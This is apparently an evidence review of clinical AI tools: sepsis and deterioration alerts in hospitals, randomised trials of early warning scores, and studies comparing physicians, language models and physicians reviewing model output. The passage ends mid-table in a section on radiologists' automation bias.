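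Results from the four sites show why a hospital cannot simply copy its neighbour's settings. A score of 35 catches 60 percent of cases at MetroHealth, but Michigan has to lower the threshold to 14 to catch as many. Oregon has the highest positive predictive value in the table despite a middling AUROC, mainly because sepsis is more common there. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, earlier research found that the old version's accuracy also varied by hospital and was worse in those with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

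There is reason to be cautious about these results. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count is not back yet, so the researchers left out patients who already met the criteria for sepsis by then. These patients made up 30 percent of all cases at Michigan, so an alert that catches 60 percent of the remaining cases catches about 42 percent of all cases. Most of the excluded patients were presumably ill enough on arrival to get attention anyway.

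The other reason is that Sepsis-3, as the researchers applied it, counts only patients who received both cultures and antibiotics. If every clinician missed a case, the data would show the patient as not having sepsis, and an alert for that patient would count as a false alarm. An alert might also prompt a cautious physician to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient who doesn't need them, which could help turn a false alarm into a recorded case. Wong and colleagues checked for this and found that sepsis rates had not changed significantly since the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small.

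### More alerts than staff can answer

Most of these figures treat a hospital stay as one prediction, usually the patient's highest score, but staff have to deal with the alerts one at a time. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared the two ways of counting using 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals near Boston. When results were counted by patient, the revised model had an AUROC of 0.86 and gave six false alerts for every true one. When they were counted hour by hour, with eight hours for sepsis to develop, the model had an AUROC of 0.62 and gave 24 false alerts for every true one.

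Tufts had not retrained the model on its own patients, which probably made it look worse. At the four systems in the larger study, the AUROC for individual predictions was between 0.75 and 0.85 over 12 hours, which at every site was still lower than the AUROC for whole stays.

Muting the alert for several hours after it goes off reduces interruptions, and Wong and colleagues recommend some form of this. But when Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.53. They suspect that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early on, which mutes the alert when it would have been right.

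Suppose instead that a hospital gives the alerts to one person. Chan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, simulated this with records from 85,160 encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. A physician assistant covers 200 patients in a shift. The assistant has a 60 percent chance of being prompted to check a flagged patient and a 10 percent chance for anyone else, perhaps because a nurse calls. If there are more prompts than time, the assistant takes them in no particular order of risk. The share of septic patients who get checked is then

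(M / N) × (0.1 + 0.5s) / (0.1 + 0.5f)

where M is the number of patients the assistant can check, N is the 200 patients, s is the alert's sensitivity and f is the share of patients it flags.

Suppose the assistant has time for 20 checks. At one threshold in the study, the alert flags 20 percent of patients and catches 66 percent of sepsis cases. That produces 40 prompts, and about 21 percent of the septic patients get checked. A lower threshold flags 40 percent of patients and catches 78 percent of cases, but it produces 60 prompts. Only about 16 percent of the septic patients then get checked, because the extra false alarms take up more of the 20 checks.

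This is also why a model with a higher AUROC can be less useful. On the New York data, Epic's revised model had an AUROC of 0.826, and a model that Chan and colleagues trained had 0.806. AUROC measures performance over the whole range of thresholds, but an assistant with little time can use only the very top of the list, where the Chan model had more of the true cases. When the assistant could check between 10 and 30 patients, the Chan model found 13 percent more cases on average and up to 23 percent more, with each model at its own best threshold.

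These results come from simulated patients, and the chances of 60 and 10 percent were a clinician's estimates rather than measurements from the wards, so the exact gains could easily be different elsewhere. Whatever the gains, a hospital that chooses a model by AUROC alone is giving weight to thresholds that would produce more alerts than its staff could ever handle. Setting the threshold to suit the available staff also takes few resources. In the simulation, a fixed threshold found up to 40 percent fewer cases than the best one, and the hospital would have needed about two-thirds more staff time to make up the difference.

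### Whether the alert saves lives

Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests Epic's model reduces deaths. In that study, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis were 44 percent lower after a trauma centre introduced an alert based on the original version of the model. Epic has cited a 4 percent reduction in deaths among sepsis patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, and told *Wired* that its system had helped clinicians save thousands of lives.

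The trauma centre identified its sepsis patients from billing codes, which makes the 44 percent hard to trust. For example, a hospital might record 100 sepsis patients in the year before the alert, of whom 20 die. The odds of death are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The alert makes staff think of sepsis more often, so the next year the hospital records 100 similar patients, of whom 20 die, plus 60 mild cases that it would previously have coded as something else, all of whom survive. The odds are now 20 to 140, or 0.14, which is 43 percent lower even though the number of deaths hasn't changed.

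The alert may still have saved lives. Each hour of delay in treating sepsis is associated with about a 4 percent increase in mortality, so a warning that reached staff a few hours early and led them to act could well prevent deaths. The 2026 validations did not test this. Wong and colleagues had no comparison group that could show an effect on deaths, and in Massachusetts the clinicians never saw the scores.

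## Early warning systems tested on hospital wards

The best way to find out whether an alert saves lives is to choose at random which clinicians see it. Two American teams have done this with early warning systems that look for any kind of decline, not only sepsis. In one trial, about a third fewer patients died when staff could see the score, but in the other the score made no measurable difference.

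### A score based on nurses' concern

Nurses often sense that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change much. The patient may look paler, or their blood pressure may take longer to recover after a nurse turns them in bed. A worried nurse checks on the patient more often, takes readings that hospital policy doesn't require and types comments beside them. Other staff rarely look at those comments, according to Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021) in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*. With a paper chart, a nurse could circle a value in red or put a coloured sheet at the front to alert colleagues.

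The same group built CONCERN to make that worry visible. The software analyses when and how often nurses record observations, and what they write, to estimate the patient's risk of decline over the next 24 hours. It updates the estimate every hour and shows it as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list clinicians see when they log in, without interrupting them with a message.

CONCERN deliberately uses the nurse's suspicion so that it can share it with the rest of the team, whereas relying on clinicians' suspicions was a flaw in Epic's original sepsis model.

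Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the score in 74 wards and intensive care units at four hospitals in two health systems in the north-eastern United States. They randomly chose 37 units to show the score, and the rest carried on as usual. All units followed the same rules on when to call for help. Each health system took part for a year between October 2020 and October 2022, and *Nature Medicine* published the results in April 2025.

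The team analysed 60,893 hospital stays and recorded the first serious event in each.

| First event | Score shown (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 36% lower |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 25% higher |

Patients in the units with the score also went home sooner, after an average of 158 hours instead of 173. That is a reduction of 8.6 percent, although the paper's headline figure is 11.2 percent. Cardiac arrests and readmissions within 30 days did not differ significantly.

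The death rates were 0.55 percent with the score and 0.95 percent without it. The difference is 0.40 percentage points, or 4 deaths in every 1,000 stays, so hospitals would have to show the score, a coloured icon, for 250 stays to prevent one death. NEJM Journal Watch gives the same figure, which is based on the raw death rates. If the score lowers the usual rate of 0.95 percent by the adjusted 36 percent, the difference is 0.34 points and the number of stays needed rises to about 295.

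### Why the true effect may be smaller

Random assignment removes many of the usual doubts. For instance, Covid and staff shortages affected units with and without the score during the same months. It is still surprising that an icon could prevent a third of deaths, because the software has to flag the patient in time, somebody has to respond, and the treatment has to work. If each of these happened 70 percent of the time, deaths would fall by 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34 percent. Few wards respond to alerts that reliably, and some patients die no matter how early their treatment starts.

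The way the researchers counted deaths may have exaggerated the effect. They stopped following each patient at the first serious event, so someone who was unexpectedly moved to intensive care and died there a week later was counted as a transfer, not a death. Using the score increased unplanned transfers to intensive care, so some deaths could have been left out of the count.

The adjusted figures imply roughly 100 fewer deaths and 100 more transfers than expected in the units with the score. The counting method could explain the whole fall in deaths only if nearly all of the extra patients transferred died, which is unlikely. If a quarter of them died, the reduction would be about 27 percent instead of 36.

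The researchers may also have distorted the results by excluding patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order, or moved to comfort care, before a serious event. A red icon might prompt a physician to discuss dying with a patient's family a day earlier than usual. If the family then chose comfort care, the patient's death would not be counted in the results for the units with the score, even though nobody had prevented it.

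The team also had to correct for differences between the groups. By chance, 12 of the units without the score were intensive care units, compared with 9 of those with it. The raw rate of sepsis was 22 percent lower with the score, but only 7.5 percent lower after adjustment, so the result depends heavily on whether the adjustment was right.

Some flaws favour CONCERN, but patient transfers could work against it. Patients moved between units so often that the team dropped its plan to compare whole units and compared patients instead. If a red icon led to early treatment on one ward and the patient then recovered on another without the score, some of the benefit would be counted under usual care.

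These problems cast more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence. The rise in transfers is good evidence that staff treated patients differently when they could see the score. But the people who designed CONCERN also ran the trial, so other researchers need to repeat it and count every death in hospital. Hospitals that adopt CONCERN may also need more intensive care beds. Liu, in an otherwise enthusiastic commentary for JournalFeed, recommends adding the beds before introducing the system.

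### The Virginia trial

The University of Virginia tested CoMET, a system that depends much less on nurses. It analyses the heart's electrical signal and the patient's breathing, which bedside monitors record continuously, and combines them with laboratory results and vital signs. Every 15 minutes it displays how far the patient's risk of a crisis has risen above normal.

The trial took place on one 85-bed floor for heart patients. According to its protocol, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2021), the researchers divided the rooms into 14 groups and randomly chose which would have the display, choosing again every two months. They gave more than 50 teaching sessions before the trial started, and research staff joined ward rounds to explain the scores. If a score rose by 2 or more within three hours, the guidelines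 suggested that a nurse assess the patient and consider calling a physician, but these steps were optional.

The main measure was how many of the first 504 hours (21 days) a patient spent free of a crisis. A crisis meant death, cardiac arrest, or an emergency operation, breathing tube or transfer to intensive care. A patient who went home well scored 504, one who needed emergency intensive care in hour 26 scored 25, and one who died scored zero.

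*A randomized controlled trial of artificial intelligence-based analytics for clinical deterioration* (Keim-Malpass, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the display made no difference to this measure over 10,422 hospital visits. Patients who had a crisis went somewhat longer before it when their bed had a display, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. The score did contain information, since patients with a large spike stayed in hospital for an average of 6.8 days, twice as long as the others.

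The trial's one serious weakness was that clinicians moved 11 percent of the patients into or out of beds with a display. The researchers had expected to lose about that many patients to bed changes and had enrolled enough people to allow for it. They had also assumed that the display would not influence bed assignments, but Malpass, Jones and colleagues report in *Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Based Risk Analytics for Early Detection* that the patients whom clinicians moved to display beds were sicker.

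In an invented example, a thousand patients start in beds with a display and a thousand in ordinary beds, and 50 in each group are heading for a crisis. The display prevents 15 of the 50 crises in its group, leaving 35. Clinicians notice that 15 of the 50 at-risk patients in ordinary beds look unwell and move them to beds with a display. The researchers stop counting patients when they change beds, as the Virginia protocol required, so the ordinary beds also end up with 35 crises. The trial shows no difference, although the display prevented nearly a third of the crises in its group.

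The same movement makes the cost results hard to interpret. Hospital costs and charges were 10 to 22 percent higher for patients with the display, possibly because it led to more treatment or only because sicker patients were more likely to have it.

All the beds were on the same floor, so nurses could also apply what they learned from the display to patients without one. The trial is therefore weak evidence that CoMET is useless, but it gives hospitals no reason to expect a benefit. The researchers had helped develop the system, so they had little reason to play down its results.

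The protocol describes an earlier trial of a related idea, in which a heart-rate score reduced deaths by about 20 percent among more than 3,000 very premature babies. Premature babies are prone to one particular danger, sepsis, whereas adult heart patients can get worse in many ways. The adults on this floor also had ordinary heart monitoring whenever a physician ordered it, with or without the display, so the new score may have had less to add.

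### Comparing a hospital with its own past

Most of the evidence on early warning systems comes from hospitals that compared their patients before and after introducing one. RWJBarnabas Health (2026) did this for 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 of its hospitals in New Jersey. It used the Epic Deterioration Index, which is separate from Epic's sepsis model and combines vital signs, laboratory results, nursing assessments and age.

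In *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, Pennic (2026) describes a system that alerted the rapid response team, which brings critical care staff to patients on ordinary wards, on its mobile devices when a patient's score passed 60. After the alerts were introduced, a team was called in during 37.5 percent of high-risk stays, up from 25.3 percent. The death rate among these patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent, and transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly.

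The odds of dying fell by 24 percent before adjustment and by 18 percent after the researchers adjusted for patients' risk, so about a quarter of the improvement came from differences between the earlier and later patients. The researchers could adjust only for recorded differences. A new antibiotic policy, better staffing or a change in which patients the hospitals admitted could also lower the death rate, and in a before-and-after study that drop would look like an effect of the alert.

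The alerts may also have added milder cases to the later group, as may have happened in the trauma centre's study of Epic's sepsis alert. If nurses took readings more often after the rollout, a patient's score had more chances to pass 60 because of one brief bad reading.

RWJBarnabas also trained its staff while introducing the alerts, so the study cannot separate the software's effect from the training's. Stephen O'Mahony, the study's senior author, does not try to separate them, and credits the benefit to "the partnership around the algorithm" rather than to the algorithm itself.

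St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto made a stronger comparison when it evaluated CHARTWatch. The system calculates risk from more than 100 items in the patient's record. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) looked at general medicine patients before and after the alerts began in November 2020, and at patients on heart, lung and kidney wards, which never received the alerts. They left out patients receiving palliative care.

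| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Adjusted change | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine, with alerts | 2.1% | 1.6% | 26% lower | 45% lower to no change |
| Other wards, without alerts | 2.1% | 1.9% | 11% lower | 37% lower to 28% higher |

Deaths fell on both sets of wards, so something other than the alerts may have helped patients. Verma and colleagues therefore estimated how much more deaths fell on the general medicine wards than on the others. Their best estimate was a 21 percent reduction, but the plausible range was from a 50 percent reduction to a 24 percent increase. The 26 percent figure that most people quote does not include this comparison.

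The SGEM (2024), a podcast that reviews emergency medicine research, points out that a different outcome for just seven patients would have made even the 26 percent statistically insignificant. The study also spanned the start of the pandemic, and the later period had almost no influenza admissions, although the researchers tried to allow for this by excluding patients with COVID-19 or influenza. Four of the authors invented CHARTWatch and could gain shares in the company that acquired it. The result may well be right, but it is too uncertain to settle whether the alerts work.

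*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) studied the Epic Deterioration Index at Stanford without assigning patients at random. It used a regression discontinuity design, which compares patients whose scores fell just below the alert threshold with those just above it. If the threshold were 60, for example, a patient at 59 and one at 61 would be about equally ill, but only the second would set off an alert. Among 9,938 patients, the alert cut the share who needed a rapid response team, intensive care or resuscitation by 10.4 percentage points.

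This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, though it applies mainly to patients near the threshold. The outcome is also hard to interpret because it counts a call to the rapid response team as a bad result, while the alerts at RWJBarnabas were supposed to save lives by prompting more of those calls.

### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

The largest randomised trial of a sepsis alert, covering 60,055 patients, tested a three-item checklist rather than AI. Hospitals in Saudi Arabia programmed their electronic records to check for fast breathing, low blood pressure and confusion. Solomon (2024) reported in the HealthDay news article *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* that fewer patients died in hospital within 90 days when staff could see the alerts. Staff also ordered more lactate tests and intravenous fluids for patients with an alert, which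 could plausibly explain the lower death rate.

The 45 wards switched on their alerts in random order, five wards every two months, between October 2019 and July 2021. Most patients without alerts were therefore treated early in the trial, and most patients with alerts were treated later, after Covid arrived. The researchers could compare wards within the same months, but hospitals were changing so fast that this required careful statistics.

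The 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes two smaller trials that measured how fast patients received antibiotics. In one, of 598 sepsis patients in an emergency department, an alert in the patient's record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median wait for antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. Patients also spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, instead of 22.5.

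In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent, but the median wait fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. The model was very accurate, with an AUROC of 0.93, but staff were already quick, so it could save little time. The American hospital had a longer delay to reduce and also had a pharmacist help reduce it.

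*Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review from October 2026, describes the results of randomised trials as mixed and includes a sepsis trial in which the alert made no material difference.

### An alert needs somebody to act on it

A trial in the Netherlands shows that an accurate risk score can have little effect on care by itself. Specialists at Maastricht's university hospital assessed patients in the emergency department and saw a machine-learning estimate of risk for a randomly selected group of them. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) reports that the estimate had an AUROC of 0.84 but changed the treatment plan for only 1 of the 644 patients whose physicians could see it. Length of stay and use of intensive care were similar with and without the estimate. Physicians who were asked said the score added little to what they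 knew.

Alerting physicians to high-risk heart tracings had a much larger effect in another randomised trial, *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, which included 15,965 patients. Patients with high-risk tracings received more intensive care when their physician got an alert, and 0.2 percent of them died of heart causes, compared with 2.4 percent without an alert. There were few such deaths in either group, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 44 to 99 percent.

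So hospitals should probably send alerts straight to a team whose job is to respond. RWJBarnabas did this, and St. Michael's did a version of it. Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) explains that senior staff assess a flagged patient right away and nurses then check on them every one to two hours.

But sending a team does not guarantee a better outcome. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St. Louis sent alerts for some patients to its rapid response team and withheld them for others. Of the patients whose alerts reached the team, 17.8 percent went to intensive care, compared with 18.2 percent of the others. With only 571 patients, the trial was too small to detect a modest change in deaths.

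CONCERN also fits poorly with the view that alerts need a fixed response. Like the Virginia display, it showed a score and left staff to decide how to respond. One possible explanation for the different results is that a red CONCERN icon usually means a nurse is already worried. A physician who sees it can ask the nurse why, and the nurse can point to the patient's colour or confusion. A rising CoMET score gives staff less to discuss, since it may come from a subtle change in heart rhythm that nobody at the bedside has noticed. No trial has compared the two systems directly, and flaws in both trials could explain some of the difference.

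Some researchers have tried to measure the value of responding to alerts by comparing those that staff acted on with those they didn't. In a study of TREWS, a sepsis alert at five hospitals, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded within three hours, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a Korean study from 2026, found that 1.06 percent of patients had a cardiac arrest on the ward when staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours of an alert, compared with 2.07 percent when staff did not.

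These figures probably overstate the benefit. Staff may be slowest to respond on the busiest nights, when patients are in more danger for other reasons. In the Korean study, a patient whose heart stopped two hours after the alert, before anyone came, would also count as untreated. Patients counted as treated had to survive until somebody reached them, which makes responding look more effective than it is.

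In October, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) published the plan for a better Korean test, a randomised trial at several hospitals, in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*. The team includes employees of the software company VUNO.

In all of these studies the software was decision support, so the nurse or physician who received the alert remained responsible for the patient.

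### Whether a hospital could manage with fewer nurses

Most of these systems gave staff more work. RWJBarnabas called its response teams to about 12 more of every 100 high-risk stays. In Toronto, checking a flagged patient every one to two hours means 12 to 24 checks a day. None of the trials tested whether software could make up for having fewer nurses, so even CONCERN's success is no evidence that it could.

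Some hospitals have used risk scores to direct nurses' time. At St. Michael's, the nurses in charge of a shift used CHARTWatch's information when assigning nurses to patients. This may let the same staff protect more people, but it still relies on having an experienced nurse free for the sickest patients.

MDedge's *Using a Real-Time Prediction Algorithm to Improve Sleep in the Hospital* describes the closest thing to a test of less monitoring, a randomised trial in which an algorithm identified patients who could safely go without overnight vital-sign checks. The trial aimed to reduce delirium, a state of confusion that poor sleep can bring on, not to employ fewer nurses. It is also much easier to give up checks that a stable patient doesn't need than to give up the nurse who would notice if that patient deteriorated.

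Automatic sensors could take over more of the measuring. A Saudi research centre is recruiting for a planned 13,160-patient trial of wireless monitoring on hospital wards, according to DecenTrialz's *Wireless Monitoring for Clinical Deterioration*. The trial will test whether the sensors reduce deaths and failures of the heart and lungs. If they do, hospitals will have a good reason to buy them, but will still need to know what happens when the sensors replace some of the staff.

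CONCERN would be a particularly poor replacement for nurses. In Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, Rossetti says it "would not work without the decisions and expert opinions of nurses’ data inputs".

Suppose a nurse with five patients normally checks each one three times in a shift, but checks a worrying one six times. The software detects the three extra checks. With ten patients, the nurse may have time for only three checks each, however worried the nurse is. The record then looks the same for the worrying patient as for the other nine, and the icon may stay green.

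Sensors would cause a similar problem if they replaced the nurse's readings. A device that measures every patient once a minute produces far more data than a nurse, but the frequency of its readings doesn't reflect which patients worry the nurse. A system like CoMET could still work with those readings, but someone would have to respond when the score rose. The Virginia trial did not find that patients did better even with the usual nurses there to respond.

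## How physicians and language models perform apart and together

The alerts on hospital wards estimate a patient's risk, but staff must work out what is wrong. A language model can also suggest a diagnosis and a treatment. In the best comparisons from 2025 and 2026, language models matched or beat physicians at diagnosis from written information. But a physician's review does not reliably make the model's answers safer, because physicians accept some wrong answers and reject some right ones.

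### Emergency patients in Boston

The strongest comparison, in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2026), used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues gave the records to two senior physicians and to o1, a language model that OpenAI released in December 2024. For every patient, each physician and o1 wrote a list of possible diagnoses at three points in the stay. Two other physicians then scored the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. The table gives the share of lists that scored 4 or 5, meaning they contained the correct diagnosis or something very close.

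| Information available | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, o1 was right about 51 of them and the two physicians about 42 and 38. By admission, the better physician was only two patients behind o1. The model's lead was largest on arrival, when the record contained the least information and an emergency department has to decide quickly.

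The scorers nearly always said they could not tell whether a list came from a person or a machine, so prejudice about AI is unlikely to explain the result. However, they gave the same score only 54 percent of the time, so a gap of two patients means little.

The physicians in this test read a file, as o1 did, but a physician in the room might have noticed that the patient was grey and sweating. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected to a press release that said the AI had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The task was to write a second opinion, not to manage a patient in real time. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues similarly write that emergency decisions are often more about how urgent a case is and where the patient should go than about the exact diagnosis.

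They also tested treatment decisions, using five written cases and a scoring guide that 25 experts helped develop. An early version of o1 scored a median of 89 percent. Physicians in a previous study had scored 34 percent with ordinary reference sources and 41 percent with GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The gap is very large, but it is based on only five cases. In another of their experiments, the early o1 was not significantly better than physicians at listing dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Listing those diagnoses arguably matters more for safety than the average score.

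Physicians also tend to like these models' explanations. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), five physicians compared an AI's discussions of difficult published cases with the experts' original discussions. They rated the AI's discussions higher on every measure and correctly identified the author only 26 percent of the time.

### Clinic patients who talked to an AI first

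*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could question patients itself, rather than rely on a hospital record of what someone else had thought to ask. The study used Google's AMIE at a primary care clinic belonging to the same Boston hospital. A hundred patients typed answers to AMIE's questions up to five days before an urgent appointment. A physician watched every conversation live, with instructions to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if the advice could cause harm, or if the patient asked. The physicians did not have to stop any conversations, but they stepped in to clarify or correct something in three.

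The patients then saw a physician or nurse practitioner as usual. Eight weeks later, three physicians used the medical records to settle on a final diagnosis for each of the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE's list of up to seven possibilities included the final diagnosis for 88 patients, and it was first on the list for 55. Evaluators who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as good and as safe as the clinic's, but found the clinic's plans more practical and better value for money.

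AMIE was at a disadvantage because it could not examine anyone, but the comparison also favoured it. The clinicians received AMIE's list before the appointment, and most of those who answered a survey had looked at it, so some of their diagnoses may have come from AMIE. No test confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the patients, so it relied on a clinician's judgement.

The patients were also fairly low-risk. Clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. Two more patients had to leave the study when the chat revealed that they wanted to discuss one of these instead of the complaint they had booked for. A hundred conversations are too few to rule out rare dangers. A system that needed stopping once in every 50 conversations would have about a 13 percent chance of getting through 100 without a stop.

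Specialised models can make some medical predictions better than language models. In *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration*, López Alcaraz, López Moran and colleagues (2026) trained a model on the records and heart tracings of 27,062 intensive care patients. It predicted outcomes such as death and the need for a ventilator better than either clinicians or language models. Both improved when they were given its predictions.

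### When ordinary people ask the chatbot

AMIE's designers built it to interview patients methodically, but most people who consult a chatbot about their health use a general one and decide for themselves what to tell it. Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 volunteers written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some volunteers could consult one of three language models, and a control group used whatever source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, was led by the Oxford Internet Institute and published in February 2026.

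| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Volunteers using the same models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The volunteers who used a language model did no better than the control group. Their accuracy was 34 percent, which The Washington Post misreported as the accuracy of the chatbots themselves.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see what had gone wrong. According to Nature Asia (2026), the volunteers often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or wrong information back. People with real symptoms might do better, since a volunteer who has only read about chest pain may not think to mention that it spreads to the arm. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are also old. Still, even a model that can give the right answer is of limited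 use to people who don't know which details to include.

The right-hand column shows a separate weakness. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right level of care only slightly more than half the time. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), found the same problem in a newer product, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers wrote 60 cases and gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52 percent of its answers to emergencies. It failed to send some patients to an emergency department who had diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, or who were close to being unable to breathe.

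The 960 answers came from only 60 cases, and only some of those were emergencies, so a few difficult emergencies could account for much of the 52 percent. One reviewer, in the paper's peer review file, thought the model tended towards middling levels of urgency because of what was common in its training data. Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to read too much into o1's lead in diagnosing patients on arrival in Boston, because naming a disease correctly is a different skill from recognising that a patient needs care that day.

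### What happens when a physician checks the model

In a 2024 randomised trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored a median of 92 percent on written diagnostic cases. Physicians who could use GPT-4 scored 76 percent, and those with only ordinary references scored 74 percent. Many of the physicians had never used such a model before.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with the same cases and scoring, but used a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its assessment with the physician's and comment on the differences. The 70 physicians averaged 75 percent without AI, 82 percent when they consulted it after answering, and 85 percent when they consulted it from the start. The AI alone averaged 87 percent. This better way of working together closed most of the gap between physicians using AI and the AI alone, but adding a physician still did not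 improve on the AI's score.

*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial by Goh's group in which GPT-4 also helped physicians with treatment decisions. Physicians using it scored higher on patient-care tasks, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

For a study of skin disease, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, an assistant that answers a question and cites passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions each. They first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, and only one physician got worse.

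The paper's counts also imply how often CORA was right by itself.

| | Physician's final answer right | Physician's final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right | 577 | 67 | 644 |
| CORA wrong | 31 | 61 | 92 |
| Total | 608 | 128 | 736 |

CORA alone answered 644 of 736 cases correctly (87.5 percent), more than the physicians did with its help. The physicians gave the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases that CORA got wrong, but a wrong answer in 67 cases that CORA got right, mostly because they kept their original wrong answer.

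The same reasoning applies to any reviewer. If a model is right in a share *a* of cases, and the reviewer spoils a share *d* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, the final accuracy is

a(1 − d) + (1 − a)c

Review improves on the model only if (1 − a)c is greater than ad, where a is the model's accuracy, c is the share of its errors that the reviewer corrects, and d is the share of its right answers that the reviewer makes wrong. With CORA's accuracy and these physicians' success at correcting it, review would help only if the reviewer made fewer than 1 in 20 of its right answers wrong. The physicians did this to about 1 in 10. As the model gets more accurate, a reviewer has to overrule it more sparingly. If it were right 98 percent of the time and the reviewer still corrected a third of its errors, the limit would be about 1 in 145.

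This calculation treats all errors as equally bad. A physician's review may be worth a few unnecessary corrections if it catches the one error in a hundred that would have killed somebody. CORA's score may also be a little high, because the questions came from public test sets that could have been in its language model's training data.

### Physicians who received wrong advice on purpose

Researchers measure automation bias directly by planting errors in the AI's advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered critical evaluation of AI output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

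The physicians given sound advice scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points, averaged over six cases, of which three had flawed advice. If the whole loss came from those three, scores on them fell by about 28 points. Twenty hours of training did not prevent flawed advice from lowering scores, although the trial cannot show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

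Such training may still be worthwhile. In an earlier trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 60 physicians took a course, and only some were then given access to a language model. KAUST's *Can AI Make Physicians Better at Diagnosis?* (2026) credits the training with a gain of 27.5 percentage points. But everyone in the trial had the training, so the gain came from access to the model, which helped at least those physicians who knew how to use one.

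Neither trial compared wrong advice with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites an experiment that did, with 223 health professionals. Wrong AI recommendations made them much less accurate than they were unaided.

Experience somewhat protects people against wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

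| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
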